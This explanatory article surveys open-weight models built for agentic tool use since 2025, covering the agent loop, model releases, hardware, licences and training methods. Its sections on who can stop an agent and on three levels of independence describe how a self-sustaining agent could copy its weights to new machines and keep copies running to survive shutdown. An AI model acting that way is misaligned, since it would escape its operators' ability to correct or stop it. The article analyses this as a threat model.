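# Open-weight models trained for agentic tool use since 2025

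## What an open-weight agent is

An open-weight agent is a language model that anyone can download, running inside a program that lets it act on a computer. The program treats some of the model's text as instructions, such as to run a command, open a web page or change a file. It carries them out and passes the results back to the model, repeating this until the task ends or something fails. Since January 2025, several developers, most of them Chinese, have released models trained for this kind of work, and anyone with enough hardware can run one without an account at an AI company. Earlier agents mostly used models that stayed on their developers' servers, and they mostly worked badly. Whether the newer releases changed that depends partly on how much independence is expected of an agent, since fixing a software bug overnight requires far less of it than paying for its own servers.

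### Weights, tokens and experts

A language model is a neural network, which is made up of layers of simple computing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number called a weight or parameter, and training adjusts billions of these numbers to improve the network's output. Anyone with the weights file and some code to run it has a working model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call a model open-weight if the public can download its parameters, regardless of what else the developer withholds.

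"Open source" has a stricter definition than "open weight". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, argues that weights alone do not secure the freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system, because they leave out the training code and data. Its standard for AI, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, therefore requires developers to release the parameters, the software used to prepare the data and train the model, and all the training data they may legally share, with a detailed description of the rest. Volunteers who tested the definition passed a handful of models, including Pythia and OLMo, and failed much better-known ones such as Llama 2 and Mixtral. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which comes with the data recipe that the definition requires. Most of what the press calls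 open-source AI is open-weight AI. The weights are enough for someone who only wants to run an agent or train its model further, but not for someone who wants to know what went into the model.

Models read and write tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text. A thousand tokens come to roughly 750 English words. The model produces its answer one token at a time. Every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting both input and output. The weights do not change while the model works, so the information it needs about the task has to fit in that window. A short chat rarely fills it, but an agent that reads files and error messages for an hour easily can.

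Many of the largest open models use a mixture-of-experts design. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how chatbots turned into agents, describes this as a network containing many sub-networks, or experts, of which only a few are used for a given token. The model keeps the capacity of a very large network but needs only the computation of a much smaller one. Its total parameters determine how much memory it takes up, while its active parameters, those used for a given token, largely determine how fast it runs. *Kimi Open-Weight AI*, by the newsletter writer fafi25, gives one trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones, or about 3 per cent, for Kimi, a family of models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All trillion must still be kept accessible because the next token may use different experts, so a machine can be fast enough to run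 such a model but have far too little memory to hold it.

Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Later stages shape how it behaves, and the most important for agents is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes an attempt, the attempt receives a score, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, separates scores that reflect human preferences from scores based on results that a program can verify, such as a correct mathematical answer or working code. Agentic reinforcement learning extends the verifiable kind to long tasks. The model takes many actions in an environment, such as a copy of a software project, and the reward depends on the state of the environment at the end.

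### One turn of the agent loop

OpenAI publishes the code of its programming agent, Codex CLI, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains step by step how the agent works. In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in `README.md`, the file that introduces a software project.

Before the model receives the request, the program around it, called the harness, assembles a prompt. The prompt contains general instructions, a note on the current folder and what the agent may touch, and a list of tools, each given as a short structured description. One description contains the name `shell`, a sentence explaining that the tool runs a command and returns the output, and a list of its arguments: the command, which is required, and two optional ones, a folder to run it in and a time limit. The model receives all of this as text, which is its only connection to the machine.

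The model cannot sensibly draw anything yet, because it has not read the file. So its output is a tool call, a piece of structured text that names `shell` and gives `cat README.md` as the command, which prints the file's contents. At this point nothing has happened on the computer. The harness parses the text, runs the command, adds both the call and the file's contents to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole thing back to the model. Now the model can work from the actual file. It may call for another file, or write a command that inserts the diagram, and each time the harness does the same again. Eventually the model writes an ordinary message with no tool call in it, to the effect that the diagram is in place. That ends the turn, and control goes back to the user. (Bolin's user objects that the diagram is missing the bike shed, and a new turn starts with all the earlier history in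 the prompt.)

Two features of this loop cause a lot of trouble later on. One is that the loop ends when the model stops calling tools, whether or not the task is done. In the basic loop, nothing checks the model's closing message against the file. That message may also be a question, which is helpful if a user is there to answer it but otherwise leaves the agent halted.

The prompt also keeps growing. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and run out of context window. Codex handles this with compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter list of items meant to represent it once the prompt passes a certain number of tokens. This lets the agent continue working, but the model loses any detail left out of the list unless it looks it up again.

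The model picks the next action and writes it down. The harness does everything else, including keeping the history, executing the calls, trimming the context and enforcing any limits. Codex limits the model both through the prompt, which specifies which folders it may write to and when it should ask for permission, and by running shell commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks actions outside its bounds. The model can disregard the prompt, but it can escape the sandbox only through a flaw in the sandbox itself. Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool, so any tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

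The harness and the model are also separate products. Codex sends its requests to an address that the user can change, so, as InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) points out, it isn't tied to any one model. A user can run OpenAI's harness with a downloaded model on a local machine, with no model provider involved. A test score for an agent therefore always measures the harness and model together, and a better harness can raise it without any change to the weights.

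### Who can stop it

With a hosted model, every pass through the agent's loop is a request to the provider's servers, and the provider can refuse any of these requests. Tse and colleagues note that a provider can also restrict who gets access, monitor use, withdraw a faulty release and close the accounts of people who abuse it. The provider can do none of this with a copy of the weights on someone else's machine. Sites that distribute models can take one down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier for casual misusers, but anyone determined can find a copy that somebody stored or uploaded elsewhere. A corrected version reaches only the people who choose to install it.

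An agent running on a downloaded model stops when its machine stops, or when its operator or the company renting out the machine shuts it down. That company is less able than a model provider to tell when it should do so, because it does not process the agent's requests one by one.

An open-weight agent can still depend on a provider that can cut it off. According to fafi25, most teams that use Kimi reach it through a service run by Moonshot or another company, because the hardware is so demanding, and whoever runs that service can end their access. Unlike users of a closed model, they can then take the same model to a competitor, but they still depend on a provider. Only an agent self-hosted on hardware that its operator owns or rents directly has no such provider.

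People disagree about how much the missing off switch matters. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because, they say, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. Some of them work at Z.AI, which develops open-weight models and so has an interest in that conclusion. However, they do promise to add the risk if evidence appears, and the lack of evidence is roughly what one would expect if agents could not yet do much on their own, as was certainly the case in 2023.

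### The demonstrations of 2023

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released AutoGPT on March 30, 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. The program used GPT-4 to split the goals into smaller tasks and work through them with a web browser and a file store. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023) characterizes such agents as receiving only high-level goals at the start and needing no step-by-step guidance. AutoGPT became the top trending project on the code-sharing site GitHub, and similar programs such as BabyAGI appeared around the same time. One user gave a version called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity, and it looked up nuclear weapons and posted some unpleasant tweets.

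The agents did not do much better with more ordinary goals. They got stuck in loops, repeatedly attempting the same subtask because they had no record of having tried it. They also made things up. When a reviewer for Tom's Hardware asked AutoGPT for a company website, it produced generic copy with no facts in it, where a human designer would have asked questions first. The agent could ask permission for its next step but not what the customer wanted, and it sometimes invented abilities for itself. These failures also cost money. GPT-4 then cost at least 3 cents per thousand input tokens, so a step with an 8,000-token prompt cost at least 24 cents before any output, and an agent that repeated such a step fifty times without making progress spent at least $12.

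Zhang and colleagues give a more general diagnosis of these early agents, in which a badly formatted action, a missing result, a failed tool call or an error that the model didn't recover from could each derail the entire run. This is encouraging, since developers can train models to format actions correctly and recover from errors. The 2023 paper also found that results improved significantly when the language model could draw on the output of a separate model trained on the task. This suggests that choosing the next action was a weak point and that better harnesses alone would not have been enough.

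AutoGPT was open source and its harness ran on the user's computer, but its model ran at OpenAI. The agent was not self-hosted in any useful sense, because OpenAI could have ended any run by cancelling the user's access key. The famous demonstrations used GPT-4, although downloadable models existed. The same paper tested one of them, Vicuna, alongside GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude.

### Three levels of independence

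The term "autonomous" is too broad to be useful here. The table separates three arrangements by who corrects the work and who keeps the agent running.

| Level | Who corrects the work | Who keeps it running |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised assistant | A person, step by step or after each turn | The same person |
| Unattended task agent | Nobody, until the task is over | An operator, who supplies the machine and pays for it |
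| Self-sustaining agent | Nobody | The agent, which secures its own computing power, money and replacement copies |

The levels describe how people use a system as well as how capable it is. Codex is a supervised assistant when the user follows its work and objects to minor details. If the user turns off the permission prompts, sets a task and leaves, the same software is an unattended task agent, though it may not be a good one.

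An unattended task agent is workable if it finishes its tasks without correction, at a cost its operator can afford, and carries on after faults. AutoGPT fell short on all three counts. Whether a task is finished depends on the state of the world, not on the agent's closing message. Zhang and colleagues use the term task closure for reaching the intended final state under conditions that are safe and that others can reproduce and audit. The success rate an agent needs depends on the job. An agent that succeeds seven times in ten may be good enough for repairing code if an automatic test catches the failures, but useless for managing customer records if a failed run deletes some. The cost of a finished task also includes the failed runs. If a run costs $2 and half of the runs succeed, a finished task costs $4, plus whatever it takes to find out which runs succeeded. Commands time out, context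 windows fill up and machines restart, and a workable agent resumes the task afterward without anyone stepping in.

Each of these conditions is harder for a self-sustaining agent to meet. Its tasks include its own upkeep, such as renting a server, installing the model on it and starting a new copy. It has no operator to pay for its hardware, so it has to earn at least what the hardware costs every month. Some of the faults will also be deliberate, because a host that notices the agent may close its account. The agent then continues only if a copy is already running somewhere else or can start there. Open weights make this easier because an agent built on a downloaded model can copy both the model and its harness to another machine, while an agent built on a hosted model can copy only the harness and still depends on the provider for the model. To be self-sustaining, the agent must also be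 able to pay the rent on the new machine.

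## The model families released since January 2025

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, set off the current run of open-weight models when it published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025. It used the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell a work as long as they keep the copyright notice. R1 was a reasoning model, which wrote out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and it came close to the best closed models of the time on mathematics and programming puzzles. However, it was a weak agent. DeepSeek acknowledged in its technical report that R1 was worse than the company's previous model, V3, at calling functions and at conversations of several turns, both of which agents need constantly.

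*One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”*, by Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing models, describes a marked rise in Chinese open releases between February and July 2025. In those months, Baidu and Moonshot, which had kept most of their models closed, began releasing more of them openly. Over the next year and a half, Chinese developers added what R1 lacked, roughly one piece at a time.

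### DeepSeek

DeepSeek's V3.1, released in August 2025, could answer with or without a chain of reasoning, and the company had trained it much more heavily on tool use. But its standard format for tool calls worked only with reasoning switched off. V3.2, released that December, removed this restriction, so the model could reason, call a tool, read the result and continue the same chain of reasoning.

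Suppose an agent runs a project's tests, sees three failures and works out that the first one causes the other two. If the harness discards the reasoning after each tool call, the model has to work this out again each time from the raw test output, which uses more tokens and may lead it to a different conclusion. V3.2 kept its reasoning until the user's next message. V4, released in April 2026, kept it for the whole conversation whenever tools were involved, and had a million-token context window to hold it.

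DeepSeek released V4 in two sizes, Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash with 284 billion, and has since updated Flash to V4.1. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, counts the October version of V4.1 Flash among the leading models that Moonshot had to beat, and notes that it costs less to use than Moonshot's.

### Qwen

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3 in April 2025 in sizes from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, and users could switch its reasoning on or off. Three months later, the team released Qwen3-Coder, a 480-billion-parameter model for programming agents, along with a harness to run it in. Qwen3.5 (February 2026) could read images as well as text, so an agent could work from a screenshot.

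The later releases that matter most for self-hosting are much smaller. Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion parameters, came out in April 2026, about two months after the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Alibaba reported that the smaller model beat the larger one on the main coding tests. Qwen3.6-27B could also keep its reasoning from earlier turns, as DeepSeek's models did. Its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, appeared on 14 August 2026 with a context window that users can extend to a million tokens. By 16 September it was the most-liked model on Hugging Face, according to EconoTimes' *Qwen3.8-27B Reached No. 1 in Hugging Face's Most-Liked Ranking* (2026).

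On 4 December 2026 Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, the first open-weight model of its next generation. It has 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B*, a listing based on the model card, describes it as tuned for long agentic tasks, with a million-token context window and four settings for how much it reasons.

### Kimi and GLM

Moonshot designed Kimi K2 (July 2025) for agents from the start. It did not reason at length, but it called tools well. K2 Thinking added extended reasoning in November, and Moonshot reported that the model could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help. K2.5 (January 2026) could read images and split a job among as many as 100 sub-agents, copies of the model that work on parts of the job in parallel. K2.6 raised the limit to 300 sub-agents in April, and a version for programming, K2.7 Code, followed.

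Moonshot announced K3 in July 2026 and released the weights on July 27. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters and presents it as a model for long engineering sessions with little oversight. Moonshot trained K3 with all of its earlier reasoning in its context, and warns that its output may become highly unstable if the harness fails to pass that reasoning back or if a user switches to K3 partway through another model's session.

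The next version, K3.1 Pro, has the same number of parameters as K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes how the company trained K3 further with much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. Franzen reports that its score on a test of command-line work rose from 13 to 67 per cent, while its scores on hard academic questions rose by only a few points. Much of a large model's usefulness as an agent evidently comes from this later training rather than its size. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights went up on Hugging Face in early November.

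Zhipu, a Beijing company known abroad as Z.ai, took a similar path with its GLM models. GLM-4.5 (July 2025) combined reasoning, coding and tool use in one model. GLM-5 (February 2026) was twice the size and was designed for whole engineering projects. Two months later, Zhipu said GLM-5.1 could keep improving a single piece of work for up to eight hours. GLM-5.2 came out before K3. GLM-5.3, announced on 14 August, was an update for coding, long tasks and cybersecurity, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026).

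Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German report on the release, the model had become better at finding security holes than the company had planned, and Zhipu wanted to harden it first. In the meantime, Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, which it had already been testing in public under the name Ox Alpha.

### gpt-oss and other developers

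OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. It trained both to browse the web, run Python code and call functions that a developer defines. Users can set how much the models reason. The larger model fits on a single data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller one runs in 16 GB, which many laptops have.

MiniMax, in Shanghai, has released a series of models for coding agents, most recently M3 in June 2026. The French company Mistral released Devstral, an early small model for programming agents with 24 billion parameters, in May 2025. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 561 billion parameters, and Inkling, from the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab, has 952 billion. Poolside, another American company, makes coding models and has released Laguna S 2.1. The Chinese model Nanbeige4.3-33B and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B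 compete with the smaller Qwen models.

The table gives the developers' own figures for the main releases. Each date is when the weights came out. K means thousand tokens and M means million tokens.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Context window | Licence | New for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 671B, 37B active | 128K | MIT | Long reasoning before an answer |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Apr 2025 | 235B, 22B active | 32K, extendable to 128K | Apache 2.0 | Reasoning that users can switch off |
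| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | 1T, 32B active | 128K | Modified MIT | Training centred on tool use |
| Qwen3-Coder | Jul 2025 | 480B, 35B active | 256K, extendable to 1M | Apache 2.0 | Release with its own coding harness |
| GLM-4.5 | Jul 2025 | 355B, 32B active | 128K | MIT | Reasoning, coding and tools in one model |
| gpt-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 117B, 5.1B active | 128K | Apache 2.0 | Browsing and Python on one GPU |
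| gpt-oss-20b | Aug 2025 | 21B, 3.6B active | 128K | Apache 2.0 | The same in 16 GB of memory |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 671B, 37B active | 128K | MIT | Much stronger tool calls, without reasoning |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 1T, 32B active | 256K | Modified MIT | Hundreds of tool calls in a row |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | 671B, 37B active | 128K | MIT | Reasoning that continues between tool calls |
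| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 1T, 32B active | 256K | Modified MIT | Parallel sub-agents |
| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | 744B, 40B active | 200K | MIT | Training for whole engineering projects |
| Qwen3.5 | Feb 2026 | 397B, 17B active | 256K, extendable to 1M | Apache 2.0 | Work from images and screenshots |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Apr 2026 | 27B, all active | 256K | Apache 2.0 | Large-model coding skill at a small size |
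| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | 1.6T, 49B active | 1M | MIT | Reasoning kept for the whole conversation |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 2.8T, 104B active | 1M | Kimi K3 License | Long engineering sessions |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Aug 2026 | 27B, all active | Extendable to 1M | Apache 2.0 | Very long context at a small size |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Aug 2026 | 320B, 18B active | 1M | MIT | Images, and cheaper long context |
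| GLM-5.3 | Aug 2026 | About 750B | 1M | GLM-5.3 License | Stronger security work |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Dec 2026 | 35B, 3B active | 1M | Apache 2.0 | Long agentic tasks with few active parameters |

The most obvious change for agents is probably the larger context window. R1 could hold 128,000 tokens, while the main releases since July 2026 can hold about a million. Long windows used to require a lot of computation because the model compared each new token with every earlier one. Newer designs replace most of those comparisons with selective ones or with a running summary. GLM-5.3-Flash does both, according to gen-ai.news' *Z.ai Releases GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026). An agent with a million-token window can work for much longer before the harness has to compress its history, though the model may not make good use of everything in the window.

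### Trillions of parameters or thirty billion

The memory needs of the largest open models have grown much faster than the memory of desktop computers. A model needs memory roughly equal to its total parameters multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one. At the usual 16 bits, or two bytes, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes. Quantization can reduce this by storing each parameter with fewer bits, with some loss of accuracy. At four bits, the total falls to 1.4 terabytes. 问舟 (2026) calculates the same total for the equally large K3.1 Pro in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. That is still nearly sixty times the memory of a 24 GB graphics card, and there is little room to shrink K3 further because Moonshot already trained it to run at four bits.

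K3 also needs a lot of computation. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a technical profile of the model, gives 104 billion active parameters, more than three times as many as K2 had. Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more linked accelerators, the specialised processors that data centres use for AI. GLM-5.3 needs less, but KIberblick still puts its minimum at 217 GB. That is little more than two bits per parameter for a model of about 750 billion parameters, so anyone running it at that size is using a rather degraded copy.

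By the same arithmetic, a model of about 30 billion parameters fits on a 24 GB card at four bits. Qwen3.8-27B takes up about 13.5 GB, which leaves room for the agent's context. Unsloth's quantized version, *Qwen3.8-27B-GGUF*, comes with a single command that downloads the model and starts a local server. The server accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so many existing harnesses can use it.

Models of this size still differ a lot in speed. Qwen3.8-27B is dense, so it uses all of its parameters for every token, whereas Qwen4-35B-A3B uses only 3 billion and needs about a ninth of the computation. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *阿里千問Qwen4首款開放權重模型登場！支援百萬Token、24GB顯卡也能跑* (2026) reports that Qwen4-35B-A3B can also run on a 24 GB card. However, TrustList counts about 22 billion parameters beyond the headline figure, most of them in lookup tables. All 57 billion would take up 28.5 GB at four bits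 each, so fitting the model on the card requires moving some of them to the computer's ordinary memory or compressing them further.

Someone with a single graphics card may give up less by running a smaller model than the difference in size suggests. *性能越级千亿模型，阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that in Alibaba's own tests, Qwen4-35B-A3B outperformed Qwen3.8-Flash, which has more than 100 billion parameters, at software engineering and at generating whole code projects. Developers choose which tests to publish, so these results don't show that the small model is better overall. But Alibaba made a similar comparison for Qwen3.6-27B in April, and if both comparisons are even roughly right, coding abilities that required a server in early 2026 became available on desktop computers within the year.

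An agent's independence depends a good deal on the size of its model. Few people own 64 accelerators, so most agents built on K3 will depend on a hosting company. An agent built on Qwen3.8-27B can run on a desktop computer. Models such as GLM-5.3-Flash and gpt-oss-120b fall in between, within reach of a small firm or a determined hobbyist. The agents that nobody else can switch off will therefore mostly run on models much smaller than the best open ones, and evidence about K3 does not necessarily apply to them.

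### Licences that come with conditions

Early in this period, the leading open models came with few legal conditions. DeepSeek used the MIT licence, and Qwen3 and gpt-oss used Apache 2.0, which is similarly permissive but also covers patents. Kimi K2 used a modified MIT licence that required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name.

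K3's licence goes further by requiring a company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if the company and its affiliates have a total revenue above $20 million over any twelve months. The Chinese business site 虎嗅 (Huxiu) points out in *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) that the threshold depends on the company's size, not on what it earns from Kimi. A start-up that makes $19 million a year entirely from selling access to models needs no agreement, while a large cloud company needs one before serving its first customer. Internal use is exempt.

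Moonshot had reason to want other companies to host K3. Three days after unveiling the model, it stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Releasing the weights allowed other companies to run K3 on their own machines, and the licence gives Moonshot a claim on some of the proceeds. Huxiu reports that Moonshot sought up to 30 per cent of revenue from K3 services in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

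Other developers have drawn the line elsewhere:

- Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has a threshold of $50 million, and its licence also covers coding and office assistants that would compete with Alibaba's own. The experimental Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has no threshold at all, so any business of these kinds needs permission before using it commercially.
- MiniMax banned all commercial use of M2.7 without its written consent. It relented two months later with M3, which products earning up to $20 million a year can use if they carry a label and their makers send a single notice.
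- GLM-5.3 is free for commercial use, but organisations with an annual turnover above $10 billion must pass a security review before offering it as a service to others, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026).

Restrictive licences remain the exception. 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026) cites a Hugging Face count in which more than 80 per cent of Chinese models above 20 billion parameters have fairly permissive licences. Models that fit on one graphics card have especially few conditions, since Alibaba kept Apache 2.0 for both Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen4-35B-A3B. DeepSeek kept the MIT licence for V4-Pro. On the day it released an updated version, it raised the peak output price of its own service by 350 per cent, which makes self-hosting more attractive to anyone with the hardware.

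These terms bind companies that sell access, so they do little to stop a private person from running an agent. Their main effect on control is indirect. Most K3 users need a host, and the biggest hosts need an agreement with Moonshot, which gives Moonshot some control over where the model is easily available.

### Who builds on these models

People who download an open model often publish modified versions, which Hugging Face calls derivatives. Its summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. Qwen's total was 2.6 times that of Meta, whose Llama models were once the usual starting point. Developers were adding about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. By the autumn report the total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), roughly in line with that pace. Alibaba's own figure, reported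 by Fortune (2026) in August, is more than 300,000. It may include copies on other sites, so Hugging Face's count is safer for comparing companies.

The count of derivatives includes compressed copies and conversions to other file formats as well as models that somebody trained further for a new purpose, so a derivative is not necessarily a new product or a better model. Unsloth, the third-largest source, mainly publishes compressed versions and versions ready for further training. For self-hosted agents, compressed copies are arguably as important as retrained models, because they let people with ordinary hardware run the model at all.

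American developers now also build on Chinese models. In the first seven months of 2026, most American open releases above 100 billion parameters were adaptations of Chinese models, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's summer report. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD published the most model repositories in that period, with more than 200 each. Many of their releases were versions tuned to run well on their own chips, so the finding reflects the market for hardware as much as a shortage of American models.

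Download counts are a poor guide to how many agents people run. Alibaba told Fortune that its models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, whereas Hugging Face counted 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026, but these figures come from different counters and are not directly comparable. Models under a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all Hugging Face downloads to date where the size is known, and models above 100 billion for only 1 per cent. Most of these downloads cannot be for agents like those described here, because the main agent models are far larger than a billion parameters. A hosting company may also serve thousands of users from one download of K3, while a test server that fetches the same small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year.

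In September 2026, programs that identified themselves as agents created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face. From January to September, agents, tools and the software that connects them made up about 20 per cent of the new demonstration apps that Hugging Face could classify, up from 3 per cent in 2024. These figures do not measure how many of the agents used open weights, since a programming agent that runs on a closed model can also upload files.

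## How the models are trained to use tools

Much of the progress since DeepSeek's R1, which was poor at calling functions, has come from post-training. Developers build tools and tasks for the model to practise on, train it on recordings of successful attempts, then let it make its own attempts and reward the ones that work. Two technical reports, Moonshot's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) and Zhipu's *GLM-5* (2026), describe these steps in some detail. Academic groups have tried some of these steps on much smaller models, where they can change one thing at a time and see the effect.

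### Code and long documents

An agent acts by writing commands and structured text, so developers first train its model on a large amount of code. Zhipu trained the base model of GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, with code and reasoning data early in the sequence. It then added a middle stage built around GitHub issues, which report bugs or request features, and pull requests, which propose changes to the code. Zhipu combined each issue with the pull request that resolved it and the relevant files into one long training text. To predict the next token, the model has to work out the fix from the issue. Zhipu collected about 10 million of these pairs, totaling roughly 160 billion tokens, or about 16,000 per pair.

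Texts of that length don't fit in the window developers use for most of pre-training. Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with a window of only 4,096, because long windows need far more computation. It then trained K2 on 60 billion tokens at a length of 32,000 and extended the window to 128,000 with YaRN, a method that rescales how a model represents token positions. Zhipu increased the length in steps, training on a trillion tokens at 32,000, 500 billion at 128,000 and 50 billion at 200,000. In the later steps it used more long documents and more synthetic trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of an agent's attempt, including its reasoning, its tool calls and the results. The last step used only about 3 per cent of the tokens in this stage, but Zhipu found that it also improved the model's performance on texts shorter than 128,000 tokens. According to codepointer's *How Kimi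 K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Kimi K3 was trained with a window of a million tokens.

Even so, a model trained on long contexts may do better with short ones. When Zhipu ran GLM-5 as a search agent, accuracy fell substantially once the context passed about 100,000 tokens. Zhipu then set its harness to replace all but the five most recent tool results with a one-line note saying the result had been omitted. This raised the score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, from 55.3 to 62.0 per cent without any change to the weights. Anyone who runs GLM-5 in a harness that keeps every tool result will therefore get a somewhat worse agent than the one Zhipu tested.

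### Invented tools and tasks

The web contains plenty of code but few records of an agent working through a job, and connecting a partly trained model to thousands of real services would be expensive and threaten people's privacy. So Moonshot simulated most of these services. It collected more than 3,000 real tool descriptions from GitHub, written for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. It then used a language model to generate over 20,000 more by dividing broad areas, such as financial trading and robot control, into specific applications and writing tools for each.

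Moonshot gave different selections of these tools to thousands of simulated agents, each with its own instructions. Each agent received tasks, each with a rubric listing what counted as success. One model played the user and another simulated the tools. The tool simulator had to keep track of changes, so that a flight cancelled in one step was still cancelled three steps later, and it sometimes returned errors or partial results on purpose. A judge model then compared each trajectory with the rubric and discarded those that failed. Moonshot says this produced tens of thousands of training examples.

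A simulated tool can accept a call that the real one would reject. Moonshot acknowledges this and used real sandboxes for programming, where the code runs and tests check whether it works. *ToolVerse* (Zhou, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gets some of the same benefit with fewer resources. It had a model write each tool as a working Python function with a small database behind it, and kept only the toolsets that passed automatic tests, which left about 4,438 tools in 422 environments. The database stores changes such as a cancelled flight, so the simulation doesn't rely on a model to keep track of them.

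Zhipu relied more on real software. It built over 10,000 environments from issues in thousands of projects, in nine programming languages. Each environment scores the agent with two groups of tests. Tests that failed before the original fix and passed after it show whether the agent has fixed the bug, and tests that passed both times show whether it has broken anything else. Zhipu also had models write several thousand command-line tasks, and another model checked these for shortcuts that would let an agent pass without doing the work.

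For search tasks, Zhipu built a network of facts from more than two million web pages and had a model turn parts of it into questions. The company removed any question that a model without tools could answer in at least one of eight tries, since such questions are no use for training a model to search. It also removed questions that an early agent solved in a few steps and those with more than one defensible answer.

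### Copying successful attempts

Developers first train the model to imitate this material, which they call supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to predict the tokens that the agent wrote in successful trajectories, including the exact format of each tool call. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, measured the effect on TravelPlanner, a test in which an agent looks up flights, hotels and restaurants and must produce an itinerary that meets a budget and other constraints. They had a DeepSeek model attempt 5,000 invented requests and kept its 1,198 fully successful trajectories. Training on those raised the share of test tasks that a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters solved from 0.1 per cent to 19.7 per cent.

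An agent trained only on trajectories without mistakes has no examples of how to recover from one. Zhipu therefore kept mistakes in GLM-5's training trajectories but excluded them from the training loss. When a trajectory contained a wrong command followed by its correction, the model was trained to produce only the correction.

Zhipu also used this stage to teach GLM-5 to reason before every tool call and, in programming sessions, to continue from the reasoning of earlier turns. The DeepSeek models show the benefit of this, but it uses more tokens. According to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*, K2 Thinking used 140 million tokens to complete one set of standard tests, more than any other model the testers had tried. A model trained this way, such as Kimi K3, also relies on having its earlier reasoning in the prompt.

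The main dispute over how Chinese developers train their models is about where the trajectories come from. Training one model on another's output, called distillation, is routine when the teacher is an open-weight model whose licence allows it, as in the travel experiment. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing models. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and said they had targeted its reasoning, coding and tool use.

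DeepSeek had answered the earlier charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. Its researchers said R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model had been trained on web pages containing text from such models, as any model trained on the recent web will have been. According to Moonshot's report on K2, candidate answers came from the company's own earlier model and in-house specialist models. Zhipu openly used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to check that difficult problems could be solved, which is very different from copying their answers.

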